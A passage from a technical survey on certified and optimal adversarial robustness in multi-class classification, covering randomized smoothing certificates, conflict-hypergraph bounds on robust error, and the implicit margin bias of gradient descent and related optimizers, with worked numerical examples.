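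Even so, the choice of pairwise formula often matters much less than the value of L. The easy way to get a guaranteed L is to multiply the constants of all the layers. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) reports a product of about 23 billion for an ordinary 110-layer network, while a search near actual images found a constant of only 235. The search result is an estimate and can't support a certificate. A certificate based on the product would be uselessly small with either formula, even with only two classes. For a network designed to have a small constant, the product was 37 and the search found 22.

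### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives any classifier a known limit of this kind, whatever its design. As Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, describe it, the method makes many copies of an image, adds bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ to every number in each copy, and runs an ordinary classifier on all of them. The smoothed classifier's answer is the class that comes up most often. If pA is the probability of that class and pB the probability of the runner-up, the prediction can't change within a Euclidean distance of

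(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point with a share p of the area under a standard bell curve to its left. It is 0 for p = 0.5, about 1.28 for p = 0.9 and about −1.28 for p = 0.1.

Moving the image by r moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by r. Among all classifiers that return class A with probability pA before the move, Cohen and colleagues look for the one whose vote share for A falls the most. An argument similar to the Neyman-Pearson rule shows that this classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the move. Its Φ⁻¹(pA) falls by exactly r/σ, which is therefore the largest fall possible for any classifier. By the same reasoning, the runner-up's Φ⁻¹(pB) can rise by at most r/σ. Class A stays ahead as long as Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB) is greater than 2r/σ before the move, which gives the formula. This is the g/(2L) certificate again, with Φ⁻¹ of the vote shares as the scores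 and L = 1/σ.

With two classes, pB is 1 − pA, and the formula becomes σΦ⁻¹(pA). Cohen and colleagues also used this shorter formula in their experiments with ten and 1,000 classes. Their procedure uses 100 noisy copies to guess the top class and another 100,000 to find a cautious lower limit for pA. It then treats all the other classes as one class with probability 1 − pA, and gives a certificate only if the lower limit is above one half. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, says that replacing pB with 1 − pA is common in the literature and does the same. *RRISE* (2026) also uses the shorter formula.

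This reduction to "top class versus the rest" keeps the certificate valid, because no single rival can get more votes than all the rivals together. But it gives a smaller radius. Suppose pA is 0.45 and pB is 0.10, with the remaining votes spread over other classes. The merged rival has 0.55 of the votes, more than the top class, so the reduction certifies nothing. The multi-class formula uses half the difference between Φ⁻¹(0.45), about −0.13, and Φ⁻¹(0.10), about −1.28, which gives a radius of about 0.58σ.

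The loss is small when the top class has nearly all the votes. With pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.005, the reduction gives a radius of 2.33σ and the multi-class formula gives 2.45σ. The loss is more likely to be large under heavy noise, which spreads the votes over more classes, but a larger σ also makes large radii possible.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the multi-class formula is the best possible when only pA and pB are known. If only pA is known, no formula can beat the two-class one, since all the other votes might belong to one class. The reduction is loose, then, because it discards pB. Cohen and colleagues still used it to certify correct answers on 49% of test images from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, at a radius of 0.5, and on 37% at a radius of 1.0.

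### Why researchers keep the shortcut

The multi-class formula is never worse for given pA and pB, but people still use the two-class one because these probabilities have to be estimated from a limited number of noisy copies. The certificate must allow for an unlucky sample, usually with a failure probability of at most 0.001. Merging the rivals turns each noisy copy into a coin flip between the top class and everything else. The statistics of coin flips are well understood, and Voráček constructed a confidence interval for this problem that no other valid interval can improve on.

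The multi-class formula needs an upper limit for every rival class, because nobody knows in advance which one is the true runner-up. The standard correction divides the permitted failure probability equally among the classes. If the total is 0.001, each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes gets one in a million. By a rule of thumb in Voráček's paper, an interval's width grows with the square root of log(1/α), where α is its failure probability, so these intervals are about 40% wider than a single interval at 0.001. The extra width can cancel the gain from knowing pB. Delattre and colleagues argue that some earlier work, including Voráček's, divided the failure probability incorrectly in the multi-class case.

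Their own solution merges only the classes that hardly matter. It starts with the top class, the runner-up and everything else as three groups. If "everything else" has more votes than the runner-up in a small first sample, the method takes classes out of that group and treats them separately. It then draws new copies and divides the failure probability among the groups. On ImageNet, this usually produced three to five groups instead of 1,000 separate classes.

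Delattre and colleagues compared ways of grouping the classes on 500 ImageNet images, with 10,000 noisy copies of each. Keeping all the classes separate did well at large radii, and merging all the rival classes did well at small ones. Merging only some of them balanced the two without extra runs of the network.

Certification still takes a lot of computation when the rival classes are merged, because both formulas use the same noisy copies. *RRISE* puts the computing time for certifying 50,000 ImageNet images with 100,000 copies each at more than 1,500 GPU-hours. Voráček reduces the computation for the two-class version by checking the evidence as it comes in and stopping once there is enough to decide whether the image is robust at the chosen radius.

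A related problem can arise even with two classes if the system may reject noisy copies. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, studied a CIFAR-10 classifier that ignores a noisy copy unless the network is more than 90% confident about it. On average, it kept 49% of the copies. Suppose that 44% of all copies go to the top class, 5% go to its only rival, and 51% are rejected. Setting pB to 1 − 0.44 counts the rejected copies as votes for the rival and certifies nothing, while the correct value of 0.05 certifies a radius of about 0.75σ.

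Khilji and colleagues calculate two upper limits for the strongest rival class, one from separate counts for each class and one from a merged count of all rival classes that excludes rejected copies. Neither limit is always lower when the number of copies is finite, so their method uses the lower one for each image. At a radius of 0.5, it certified 32% of CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 39% for ordinary smoothing with no filter. The usual formula certified 60% when it used vote shares among only the accepted copies, but those certificates were not valid. In a test on 128 images, they confirmed 12 cases where the prediction changed inside the supposedly safe radius.

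## The case that a third class changes the problem: the best achievable robust error

The optimal robust error of a problem depends only on the data and the attacker's budget. No training method, network design or combination of two-class classifiers can beat it. It is therefore a good way to test whether a third class changes the problem, because any change in this error comes from the problem and not from the method used to solve it.

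### Two classes: pairs that an attacker can merge

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, worked out the optimal robust error for two-class problems in general. They start from the observation that if an attacker can turn a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog into the same picture, no classifier can be robustly right about both. The attacker can do this when the two pictures' perturbation sets overlap, where a picture's perturbation set is all the inputs within the attacker's budget ε of it. Under the Euclidean norm, the sets overlap when the pictures are at most 2ε apart, since the attacker can then move each one halfway to the other.

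Suppose there are five cat pictures and five dog pictures, all equally likely. Cat 1 overlaps with dogs 1 and 2, dog 2 also overlaps with cats 2 and 3, and there are no other overlaps. The attacker can turn cat 1 and dog 1 into the same picture, and can do the same with cat 2 and dog 2. Any classifier gets at least one picture wrong in each pair, so the robust error is at least 20%. Every overlap involves cat 1 or dog 2, so a classifier that gets those two wrong can get the other eight right, which makes the optimal robust error exactly 20%.

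The two numbers are always equal. Drawing a line between every cat and dog that overlap gives a bipartite graph, whose points fall into two groups with lines only between the groups. The König-Egerváry theorem says that in such a graph, the largest number of connected pairs that share no points equals the smallest number of points that touch every line. Bhagoji and colleagues' theorem is essentially the same result for finite data.

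Their general version uses optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as cheaply as possible. Moving a cat onto a dog is free if the two overlap and costs 1 otherwise. If C is the lowest possible average cost and the classes are equally common, the optimal robust error is

(1 − C) / 2.

In the example, two of the five cats can move for free, so C is 3/5 and the error is 1/5.

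For two bell-shaped classes with the same spread, centred on μ and −μ, the best attack shifts every input in a class by the same amount towards the other class, and a linear classifier is optimal. If the noise has standard deviation 1 in every direction and each centre is 2 from the origin, the optimal error is 2.3% without an attack, 15.9% at a Euclidean budget of 1, and 50% at a budget of 2, because the attacker can then make the two classes coincide.

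### The conflict hypergraph

With three classes, three perturbation sets may share a single input, and an ordinary graph can't represent this because each of its edges joins only two examples. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses a hypergraph, whose edges can join any number of vertices. Each vertex of this conflict hypergraph is an example from the data. An edge joins a set of examples if they all come from different classes and their perturbation sets share at least one input, so with K classes an edge contains at most K examples.

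Their classifiers may answer at random, for instance "cat" with probability 0.7 and "dog" with probability 0.3. Let pᵥ be the probability of example v in the data, and qᵥ the probability that the classifier is right about v under the worst perturbation within the budget. The examples in any edge share an input, where each has a different correct answer. The classifier's probabilities at that input add up to 1, so the q values of these examples add up to at most 1.

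These limits are the only ones. Given any q values that respect them, a classifier can find the examples whose perturbation sets contain a given input, then set each class's probability to the highest q among the found examples of that class. These highest-q examples come from different classes and share the input, so they form an edge, and their q values add up to at most 1. The classifier can give any leftover probability to any class.

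The optimal robust error is therefore 1 minus the answer to a linear program, which is a problem with a linear goal and linear limits:

maximise p·q, subject to q ≥ 0 and Bq ≤ 1.

B is a table of zeros and ones that records which examples (columns) belong to which edges (rows). Good algorithms exist for linear programs, but this one can be enormous. The CIFAR-10 training set, for example, has ten classes of 5,000 images each, so about 10³⁷ sets of images could in principle be edges.

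### Three examples, one from each class

The smallest case that shows the effect of a third class has three equally likely examples, u, v and w, each from a different class. Suppose first that each pair overlaps but no input belongs to all three perturbation sets. The program has three limits that matter:

- qᵤ + qᵥ ≤ 1
- qᵤ + q_w ≤ 1
- qᵥ + q_w ≤ 1

Adding them up gives 2(qᵤ + qᵥ + q_w) ≤ 3, so the three values total at most 3/2. Each example has probability 1/3, so the classifier is right with probability at most 1/2. Setting every q to 1/2 achieves this bound, so the optimal robust error is 1/2. At an input where u and v overlap, this classifier picks each of their classes with probability 1/2, so it never picks the class of w.

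Now suppose that one input belongs to all three perturbation sets. The limit becomes qᵤ + qᵥ + q_w ≤ 1, so the classifier is right with probability at most 1/3, and the optimal robust error is 2/3. The pairs overlap as before, so a calculation that uses only pairwise overlaps gives 1/2 in both cases, which is correct for the first case but too low for this one.

| | Only pairs share an input | All three share an input |
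|---|---|---|
| Optimal robust error | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Best deterministic classifier | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Bound from pairs | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Dai and colleagues interpret the bound from pairs as the optimal error in a game that is easier for the classifier, where the attacker must give it a list of two classes, one of them correct. When all three examples share an input, the list rules out one class, so the classifier can guess between the other two and be right half the time.

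The triple overlap makes no difference if one of the three examples has a probability of at least 1/2, because always answering with its class is then optimal in both cases.

Both cases occur when the three examples are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 3, so that each pair is about 5.2 apart. With a Euclidean budget below 2.6, nothing overlaps and the optimal error is zero. Between 2.6 and 3, only pairs overlap and the error is 1/2. At 3, all three examples can reach the centre of the circle, and the error rises to 2/3. Dai and colleagues ran a version of this with a cloud of 1,000 points around each of three centres at distance 3 from the origin. For the tighter clouds, a classifier that cut the plane into three sectors was optimal up to a budget of 2.5. Beyond that, randomising did better, and the optimal solution gave most points a q of around 1/2.

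Under the maximum norm, there is no middle stage. Perturbation sets are boxes with sides parallel to the axes, and three such boxes that overlap in pairs always share a point. (In each coordinate, the boxes are intervals, and three intervals that overlap in pairs share a point.) So for three equally likely examples whose boxes overlap in pairs, the bound from pairs is always too low.

### Why deterministic classifiers stop being optimal

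Most deployed classifiers are deterministic, meaning that they always give the same answer to the same input. With two classes, this restriction does not raise the best achievable robust error. García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim (2023), in *On the Existence of Solutions to Adversarial Training in Multiclass Classification*, show that applying almost any threshold to an optimal randomising two-class classifier produces a deterministic one that is also optimal.

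To see why, let f be the probability that the randomising classifier answers "cat" for a given input. Each threshold t between 0 and 1 defines a deterministic classifier that answers "cat" whenever f is at least t, using the same t for every input. If the lowest f that an attacker can reach from some cat picture is 0.7, then 70% of thresholds give a classifier that is robustly right about that picture. This matches the randomising classifier's chance of being right under the worst attack. The same holds for dogs, so the deterministic classifiers' robust error, averaged over all thresholds, equals that of the randomising one. None of them can beat the optimum, so almost all of them must equal it.

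This argument works only if the classifier's output is a single number, and it fails with three classes, as the three examples show. When the examples' perturbation regions overlap in pairs but not all at once, a deterministic classifier can be robustly right about only one of the three, so its error is at least 2/3. A randomized classifier can reduce the error to 1/2.

Randomising can also help under the maximum norm, though it takes more than three examples. Suppose five equally likely examples form a ring in which each overlaps only with its two neighbours, and their classes run A, B, A, B, C. A deterministic classifier can be right about at most two of them, so its error is at least 3/5. A randomised classifier with every q set to 1/2 has an error of 1/2.

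The best deterministic classifier also becomes much harder to find. Finding it means choosing the set of examples with the largest total probability in which no two overlap. Efficient algorithms can do this in a bipartite graph, but with more than two classes the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is guaranteed to solve large cases in a reasonable time. Dai and colleagues note that in general graphs even approximate solutions can't be found efficiently. These are worst-case results, and a conflict graph from real photographs may be easier to solve.

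This is the clearest support for the view that a third class changes the problem. With two classes, randomising never lowers the optimal robust error and efficient algorithms can always find the best deterministic classifier for a finite data set, but neither result holds with three.

### The same problem from the attacker's side

*The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification* (García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim, 2022) reached the many-class result independently by extending the transport approach. Ordinary optimal transport matches two distributions, while the multimarginal version matches several at once, here one for each class.

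They describe an attacker who moves each class's examples within the budget before the classifier sees them. At each input, the classifier's best answer is the class with the most probability there. With these answers, its overall chance of being correct is the sum, over all inputs, of the largest probability from any one class. The attacker tries to make this sum as small as possible by moving examples from different classes onto the same inputs.

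In the example with a common triple overlap, the attacker moves u, v and w to the shared input. Each class then has probability 1/3 there, so the classifier is right with probability 1/3. If only pairs overlap, the attacker sends each example to either of its two overlaps with equal probability. Each of the three overlaps then has probability 1/6 from each of two classes, so the classifier is right with probability 3 × 1/6 = 1/2. Both values match the linear program's. Dai and colleagues obtain the attacker's strategy from the program's dual, a partner problem that always has the same optimal value.

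García Trillos and colleagues prove that the attacker never needs to merge more than one example from each class at the same input. With two classes, this reduces to the pairs of Bhagoji and colleagues. Their theory also covers continuous distributions and attackers who are penalized for distance instead of having a fixed limit on it, neither of which a finite hypergraph can represent.

With ten classes, merging up to ten examples at a time takes too much computation, but the calculation can be restricted to small groups. In *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds*, García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues (2024) prove a limit on how much this restriction reduces the lower bound on robust error. If the calculation ignores groups of more than L examples, each group of k > L examples in the best attack reduces the bound by at most (k/L − 1) times the probability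 mass that each class has in that group. For the common triple overlap, k is 3, L is 2 and each class has mass 1/3, so the limit is (3/2 − 1) × 1/3 = 1/6. This equals the actual reduction, from 2/3 when triples are included to 1/2 when only pairs are.

The theorem implies that triple overlaps, however common in the data, affect the bound only if the best attack depends on them.

### Cross-entropy and bell-shaped classes

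All of these results concern the error rate, but most networks are trained on cross-entropy. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) extends the theory to cross-entropy and several other losses. For cross-entropy with a fixed budget, the program keeps the same limits on overlapping examples but minimises the average of −log q instead of maximising the average of q.

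For three equally likely examples, the best cross-entropy is log 2, or about 0.69, when only pairs overlap, and log 3, or about 1.10, when all three share an input. So a third class has the same kind of effect on this loss. The optimal error rate is also a lower bound on cross-entropy, but a loose one, at 0.50 and 0.67 in the two cases. García Trillos and García Trillos also define a family of losses between the error rate and cross-entropy. These give intermediate bounds, which can be useful when the program for cross-entropy is too hard to solve.

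A different approach is to assume a simple distribution and solve it exactly. In *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020) derive exact and approximate optimal robust classifiers for two and three bell-shaped classes, which need not be equally common, under both Euclidean and maximum-norm attacks. Without an attacker, the best classifier can treat each input separately and choose the most probable class. An attacker rules this out, because the classifier's answer at one input affects whether it is robustly right about every example nearby. Dobriban and colleagues therefore needed new tools from probability theory, even for two classes. This counts against the claim that a third class changes the problem, since the difficulty comes from the attacker and adding a third class didn't prevent a solution.

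They also find that the trade-off between ordinary and robust accuracy grows as the classes become more unequal in size. A one-dimensional example with two classes shows how this can happen. Suppose 90% of inputs follow a bell curve centred on 2, the other 10% follow one centred on −2, and both have standard deviation 1. The best cutoff for ordinary accuracy is about −0.55. The best cutoff against an attacker who can shift each input by up to 1 is about −1.10, because the attack effectively moves the classes closer together, which makes it better to favour the common class more. Moving the cutoff from −0.55 to −1.10 lowers the robust error from 8.7% to 7.0% but raises the ordinary error from 1.2% to 1.9%. If the two classes were equally common, the best cutoff would be zero in both cases, and there would be no trade-off.

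### How far trained networks fall short

Dai and colleagues computed the exact optimum for two three-class problems, with 1,000 training images per class and a Euclidean attacker. One problem used the digits 1, 4 and 7 from MNIST, and the other used planes, birds and ships from CIFAR-10. They then trained networks on the same images with TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues derived from two-class theorems, and attacked the networks with one of the attacks in AutoAttack.

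On CIFAR-10, TRADES could not get the robust error much below 0.6 at a budget where the best achievable robust error was close to zero. Random guessing among three classes gives an error of 0.67, so the network had learned very little that was robust to the attack. These errors were measured on the training images, so poor generalisation can't explain them.

Larger networks helped only at the smallest budget tested, 1.0. Dai and colleagues also tried leaving out the images that even an optimal classifier could not always get right, in case these were disrupting the training. At a budget of 3, this raised the error over all the training images from 0.57 to 0.64.

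For two classes, Bhagoji and colleagues had found a gap between trained networks and the optimum, which widened as the budget grew and was especially large on CIFAR-10. Dai and colleagues report a much larger gap for three classes than in the two-class studies, and suggest that current training methods have more trouble fitting data with more classes. Their explanation is plausible, but the comparison is between separate studies. A cleaner test would be to train the same network in the same way on two of the three classes and then on all three.

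An optimal error near zero shows only that some function separates these particular images robustly, and that function might simply memorise them. A finite sample leaves gaps between images that the full distribution might fill. In the MNIST problem at a budget of 3, the optimal error was 8.8% with 1,000 images per class and 11.0% with the whole training set, because adding images creates more overlaps. The optimum for the true distribution is probably higher still, although nothing here indicates that it is near 0.6.

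### How much triple overlaps matter for real images

Dai and colleagues could not compute the exact optimum for ten classes, so they computed lower bounds on it for the full MNIST and CIFAR-10 training sets, first from pairs alone, then with triple overlaps added, and then with quadruple overlaps. At small budgets the three bounds hardly differed. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 3, the hypergraph had about 3 million triple overlaps and 10 million quadruple ones, but adding them did not change the bound. At a budget of 4, these larger overlaps outnumbered the pairs by about 100 to 1 and still made no noticeable difference. CIFAR-100 followed the same pattern.

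The solutions of the linear program show why. A triple overlap can raise the optimal error only if the pairwise constraints would allow the three q values to total more than 1, as they do when all three are 1/2. If a classifier is always right about one of the examples and never right about the other two, the total is already 1. At small budgets, few images had values near 1/2. At larger budgets on MNIST, many did, but very few of those belonged to a triple overlap. In the three-class problems, triple overlaps began to matter only once the optimal error passed about 0.4.

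García Trillos and colleagues found similar results with 100 images from each of the ten classes of MNIST and CIFAR-10. Under both the Euclidean and the maximum norm, the bounds from pairs and from triples were nearly identical when the optimal error was below 0.3. García Trillos and García Trillos repeated the comparison for cross-entropy and related losses, with 50 images each of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9. Adding triples again had little effect at small budgets.

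Dai and colleagues also computed an upper limit on the error of the best deterministic classifier. Their method puts all the examples in a random order and keeps each one that comes before everything it overlaps with. No two of the kept examples overlap, so a deterministic classifier can get them all right. An example with d overlaps is kept with probability 1/(d + 1), which makes the expected number kept easy to calculate. A weighted version of this method gave an upper limit very close to the lower bounds at small budgets, so randomising, the other novelty that comes with a third class, would gain very little there either. The gap between the upper limit and the lower bounds widened at budgets of about 3 on MNIST and 4.5 on CIFAR-10.

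Those budgets are far larger than the ones commonly used. The RobustBench leaderboard for Euclidean attacks on CIFAR-10 uses a budget of 0.5, so the perturbations of two images can overlap only if the images are within a distance of 1. The average distance from a CIFAR-10 training image to the nearest image of another class is between 8.2 and 10.9, depending on the class. Even at a budget of 2, the lower bound on the optimal error is zero, while the best provably robust network that Dai and colleagues found on another leaderboard had an error of 0.8. Without overlaps between classes, a third class can't raise the optimal error through them, so the theory in this section explains little about why present networks fail at present budgets.

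Pairs are nearly enough for computing these bounds, which is convenient because larger groups take much longer. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 4, computing the bound took about three minutes with pairs and nearly three hours with triples. With quadruples, the computation had not finished after a day.

A ten-class problem may still differ substantially from 45 separate two-class problems, because the bound from pairs puts all ten classes into one program. Dai and colleagues also solved the 45 one-versus-one problems separately and combined their optimal errors into a single bound, and the result was much lower. That method corresponds to an attacker who must choose a pair of classes before seeing the image.

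An extreme case shows how much this can lose. Suppose each of ten classes has nine equally likely examples, and each of the nine overlaps with one example from a different one of the other classes. The 90 examples then form 45 overlapping pairs. Any classifier is wrong about at least one example in each pair, so the optimal robust error is 50%. But each two-class problem has 18 examples and only one overlapping pair, so its optimal robust error is 1/18, or 5.6%, and the combined bound is also 5.6%. This gap appears even though no three examples overlap.

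## Whether margin analysis extends to many classes

Overlap between classes can't explain why networks fail at the usual small perturbation budgets, so part of the explanation must be which classifier training produces. A large network can fit its training images in infinitely many ways, some with large margins and some with tiny ones. Researchers call an algorithm's tendency to reach particular solutions its implicit bias.

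The best-known theorem about implicit bias shows that, with two classes, an ordinary training method converges to the largest possible margin, which seems to favour robustness. Researchers have since extended the theorem to many classes, other losses and other algorithms. With more than two classes, however, training no longer maximises the distance to the boundary, so the theorem can hold and still imply less about robustness.

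### The two-class theorem

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, studied linear classifiers whose score is w·x, with no added constant. They assumed the training data are separable, meaning some w classifies every example correctly, and that gradient descent minimises the logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes.

On separable data this loss has no lowest point. If w classifies every example correctly, doubling its length leaves the decision boundary in place and lowers the loss, so w keeps growing for as long as training continues. Predictions depend only on its direction. Soudry and colleagues proved that from any starting point this direction converges to that of the w that solves the following problem:

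minimise ‖w‖², subject to y(w·x) ≥ 1 for every training example.

Here ‖w‖ is the Euclidean length of w, and y is the correct class, +1 or −1. The nearest examples have a score of 1 or −1, so they lie 1/‖w‖ from the boundary, and the shortest w gives the largest margin. The support vector machine, an older method, computes this w directly.

The proof depends on how fast the loss falls off. Once an example has a large score s of the right sign, its loss is roughly e^(−s), and its contribution to each update of w shrinks at the same rate. Suppose the examples nearest the boundary have scores of 10, and others, twice as far away, have scores of 20. Relative to the length of each example vector, the nearest examples then contribute about 22,000 times as much, and this ratio keeps growing with w. Eventually only the nearest examples, known as support vectors, affect the direction of w. So w becomes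 a positively weighted sum of them, with the signs of the negative examples flipped, and only the solution to the problem above has this property.

The same effect makes the direction converge very slowly. As the pulls shrink, w grows only like the logarithm of the number of steps t. The loss falls like 1/t, but the error in the direction falls like 1/log t. Halving that error requires squaring the number of steps, for instance from 1,000 to 1,000,000.

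### What an added constant changes

Most classifiers add a constant b to the score, usually by giving every example an extra input that always equals 1, so that b becomes one more weight. The theorem applies to these extended examples, but gradient descent then minimises ‖w‖² + b² instead of ‖w‖², and the penalty on b can greatly reduce the margin.

Nar and Sastry prove a limit on the resulting margin. Let γ be the largest margin that any linear classifier with a constant could achieve, and let B be the constant that training arrives at, with w and B scaled so that the support vectors of the two classes have scores of 1 and −1. Suppose also that in certain directions, all at right angles to one another, the support vectors have the same coordinates Δ₁, Δ₂ and so on. The margin is then at most

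1 / √(1/γ² + B²ΣΔₖ²).

With γ = 1, B = 1 and a single Δ = 3, the limit is 1/√10, or about 0.32.

Two training examples are enough to produce these numbers: a positive one at (11, 3) and a negative one at (9, 3). The best boundary is the vertical line halfway between them, with a margin of 1. It needs w = (1, 0) and b = −10, so ‖w‖² + b² is 101. Gradient descent converges instead to w = (1, −3) and b = −1, which gives the same two scores but reduces ‖w‖² + b² to 11. Its slanted boundary passes 0.32 from each example. Since the second coordinate is 3 in both examples, a weight of −3 on it lowers both scores by 9, and this adds less to ‖w‖² + b² than lowering b by 9 would. But an attacker can change the second coordinate, even though it never varied in training.

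Subtracting the average of the training data would fix this example, but not all others. Nar and Sastry point out that the result depends on where the support vectors are, and nobody knows which examples those will be until training has finished. They also argue that the margin shrinks further as the support vectors occupy fewer dimensions, because each lost dimension adds a term to the sum. This is true only if B stays the same. If both points had ten coordinates equal to 3 instead of only one, B would be about −0.11 and the margin would rise to 0.69.

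Nar and Sastry use this theorem to dispute the claim that gradient descent finds the maximum margin. They blame the claim partly on terminology, since some textbooks use "max-margin" for support vector machines without a constant, whose boundary has to pass through the origin. They also write that Soudry and colleagues never mention that their result holds only in the extended space. Soudry and colleagues do mention this in the revised version of their paper, where they write out the b² term and explain that the result is not the usual support vector machine. The two papers therefore agree on the mathematics. Gradient descent finds the largest margin among classifiers without a constant, but it can fall far short of the largest margin among classifiers with a constant.

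### Score gaps and distances

With two classes, raising the lowest score for a given length of w is the same as raising the smallest distance to the boundary, but these aims differ with three classes. Suppose the classes have weights (2, 0), (0, 0) and (0, 1), and the input (1, 0) belongs to the first class. Its scores are 2, 0 and 0, so the first class leads both rivals by 2. Dividing this gap by the lengths of the weight differences, 2 and √5, gives a distance of 1 to the boundary with the second class and about 0.89 to the boundary with the third.

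Soudry and colleagues' theorem for K classes is about score gaps. For almost all separable data sets, gradient descent on cross-entropy makes the weight vectors w₁ to w_K converge in direction to the solution of this problem:

minimise ‖w₁‖² + … + ‖w_K‖², subject to a score gap of at least 1 between the correct class and every other class, for every training example.

A reduction shows why the two-class argument still works. When all the gaps are large, cross-entropy is roughly the sum of e^(−gap) over the wrong classes. Joining the K weight vectors end to end gives one long vector. Each gap is then the score of this vector on a long example, which has x in the block for the correct class, −x in the block for the wrong class, and zeros elsewhere. The 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 become 450,000 long examples with 30,720 numbers each, and one long vector has to give them all positive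 scores.

The theorem therefore carries over almost unchanged, but the margin that training maximises is a distance between long examples, and an attacker can change only x. At the solution the K weight vectors add up to zero, because subtracting their average from each one changes no gap and can only reduce the sum of their squared lengths. That sum then equals the sum of ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖² over all pairs of classes, divided by K. An example with a gap of 1 between classes i and j lies 1/‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖ from the tie between them. Training thus minimises a total over all pairs, while robustness depends on the worst pair. With two classes there is only one pair, so the total and the worst case are the same.

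Three training examples show the difference: class A at (2, 0), class B at (0, 2) and class C at (−1, −1). The solution has weights proportional to (5, −1), (−1, 5) and (−4, −4). The example closest to a tie is C, at a distance of 1.26 from a tie with A or B. The weights (6, 4), (4, 6) and (−10, −10) also classify all three examples correctly, and increase the smallest distance to a tie to 1.41. Gradient descent doesn't converge to these weights because their smallest score gap is only 4, compared with 12 for the first set, even though their overall norm is nearly twice as large.

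A large score gap still guarantees some distance from the boundary. Let ‖W‖ be the square root of the sum of all squared weights. The difference between two weight vectors is never longer than √2·‖W‖, so a training example with a smallest score gap of g is at least g/(√2·‖W‖) from the boundary. In the three-point example, this guarantees a distance of at least 0.93. So for linear classifiers the K-class theorem still implies some robustness, but it no longer implies that the margin is as large as possible. Nar and Sastry's objection also applies to K classes, because giving each class its own constant adds the squares of all K constants to the quantity that gradient descent minimises.

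### Other losses

The K-class theorem relies on the fact that cross-entropy depends only on the K−1 score gaps. Wang and Scott (2024) built a general framework on this property. *Multiclass Loss Geometry Matters for Generalization of Gradient Descent in Separable Classification* (Schliserman and Koren, 2025) describes each loss in the framework as having a template, a single function of the K−1 gaps that is the same whichever class is correct. With two classes there is only one gap, g, and the template is an ordinary two-class loss such as log(1 + exp(−g)). Many two-class definitions and proofs can be rewritten with a list of gaps in place of a single score.

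Ravi and colleagues (2024) used the framework to extend the theorem to a broad class of losses that, like cross-entropy, fall off exponentially as the gaps grow. All of these losses eventually lead gradient descent to the same kind of solution. The exponential fall-off matters even with two classes. Soudry and colleagues cite follow-up work showing that losses falling off like a power of the score do not lead to the maximum margin.

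Schliserman and Koren studied what happens before the limit, when training stops after T steps on n examples. They looked at the expected loss on new data, without an attacker. For two classes, earlier work had shown that the bound on this loss depends only on how fast the loss function falls off. For K classes it also depends on the shape of the template. With cross-entropy, the expected loss is at most about

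1/(γ²T) + 1/(γ²n),

where γ is the smallest score gap that the best weights of total length 1 can guarantee. The formula leaves out logarithmic factors, and K enters only through those.

Another natural K-class loss applies a two-class loss to each of the K−1 gaps and adds the results. It can decay as fast as cross-entropy, but Schliserman and Koren's bound for it is K times as large. They also prove that this factor of K is unavoidable, by constructing losses of this kind and data for which gradient descent's expected loss is that large. For the same γ, going from ten classes to 1,000 could therefore multiply the expected loss by 100.

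The two losses differ in how much all the gaps together can change the weights. With 1,000 classes and every gap at zero, the sizes of cross-entropy's slopes with respect to the 999 gaps add up to 0.999, because the class probabilities sum to 1. If the other loss applies the logistic function to each gap, each slope has size 0.5 and the total is 499.5. Gradient descent then needs much smaller steps, about 1/(6K) for K classes in Schliserman and Koren's analysis, compared with 1/12 for cross-entropy regardless of K.

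This does not contradict Ravi and colleagues' result about where training ends up, because Schliserman and Koren's bounds concern how many steps and examples it takes to do well. But nobody could find this effect by studying two classes, because the template then has only one gap and the choice of norm makes no difference.

### Steepest descent, Muon and Adam

Few people train large networks with plain gradient descent, so *Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass Classification* (Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis, 2025) studies a family of algorithms called normalised steepest descent. Each step uses whichever update of a fixed size lowers the loss fastest. That update depends on the norm used to measure size. With the Euclidean norm, it is the gradient rescaled to a fixed length. With the maximum norm, every weight moves by the same amount, up or down according to the sign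 of its gradient, which gives sign descent.

Fan and colleagues prove that on separable data with K classes, each algorithm in the family converges to the maximum margin, meaning the largest value the smallest score gap can take when the size of the weights is fixed. That size is measured in the algorithm's own norm. If the steps shrink like 1/√t, the difference between the achieved margin and the maximum shrinks at nearly the same rate, much faster than the 1/log t rate of plain gradient descent.

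With two classes, the proof uses the slope of the logistic loss, which is the probability that the classifier gives to the one wrong answer. The main step of the K-class proof replaces this slope with the average probability that the classifier gives to wrong answers. Moving the current weights in the direction of any weight matrix A lowers the loss at a rate that depends on A's score gaps, with each gap counted in proportion to the probability that the current classifier gives to that wrong class. If every gap is at least γ, the rate is at least γ times the average probability given to wrong answers. This average closely tracks the loss once the loss is small.

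To relate these results to robustness, it helps to go back to two classes, where the distance to the boundary is the score divided by the dual norm of w. An algorithm that maximises the score for a given norm of w therefore maximises the distance in the dual of that norm:

| Training algorithm | Norm of the weights | Distance it maximises with two classes |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Euclidean | Euclidean |
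| Sign descent | maximum | 1-norm |
| Coordinate descent (one weight at a time) | 1-norm | maximum |
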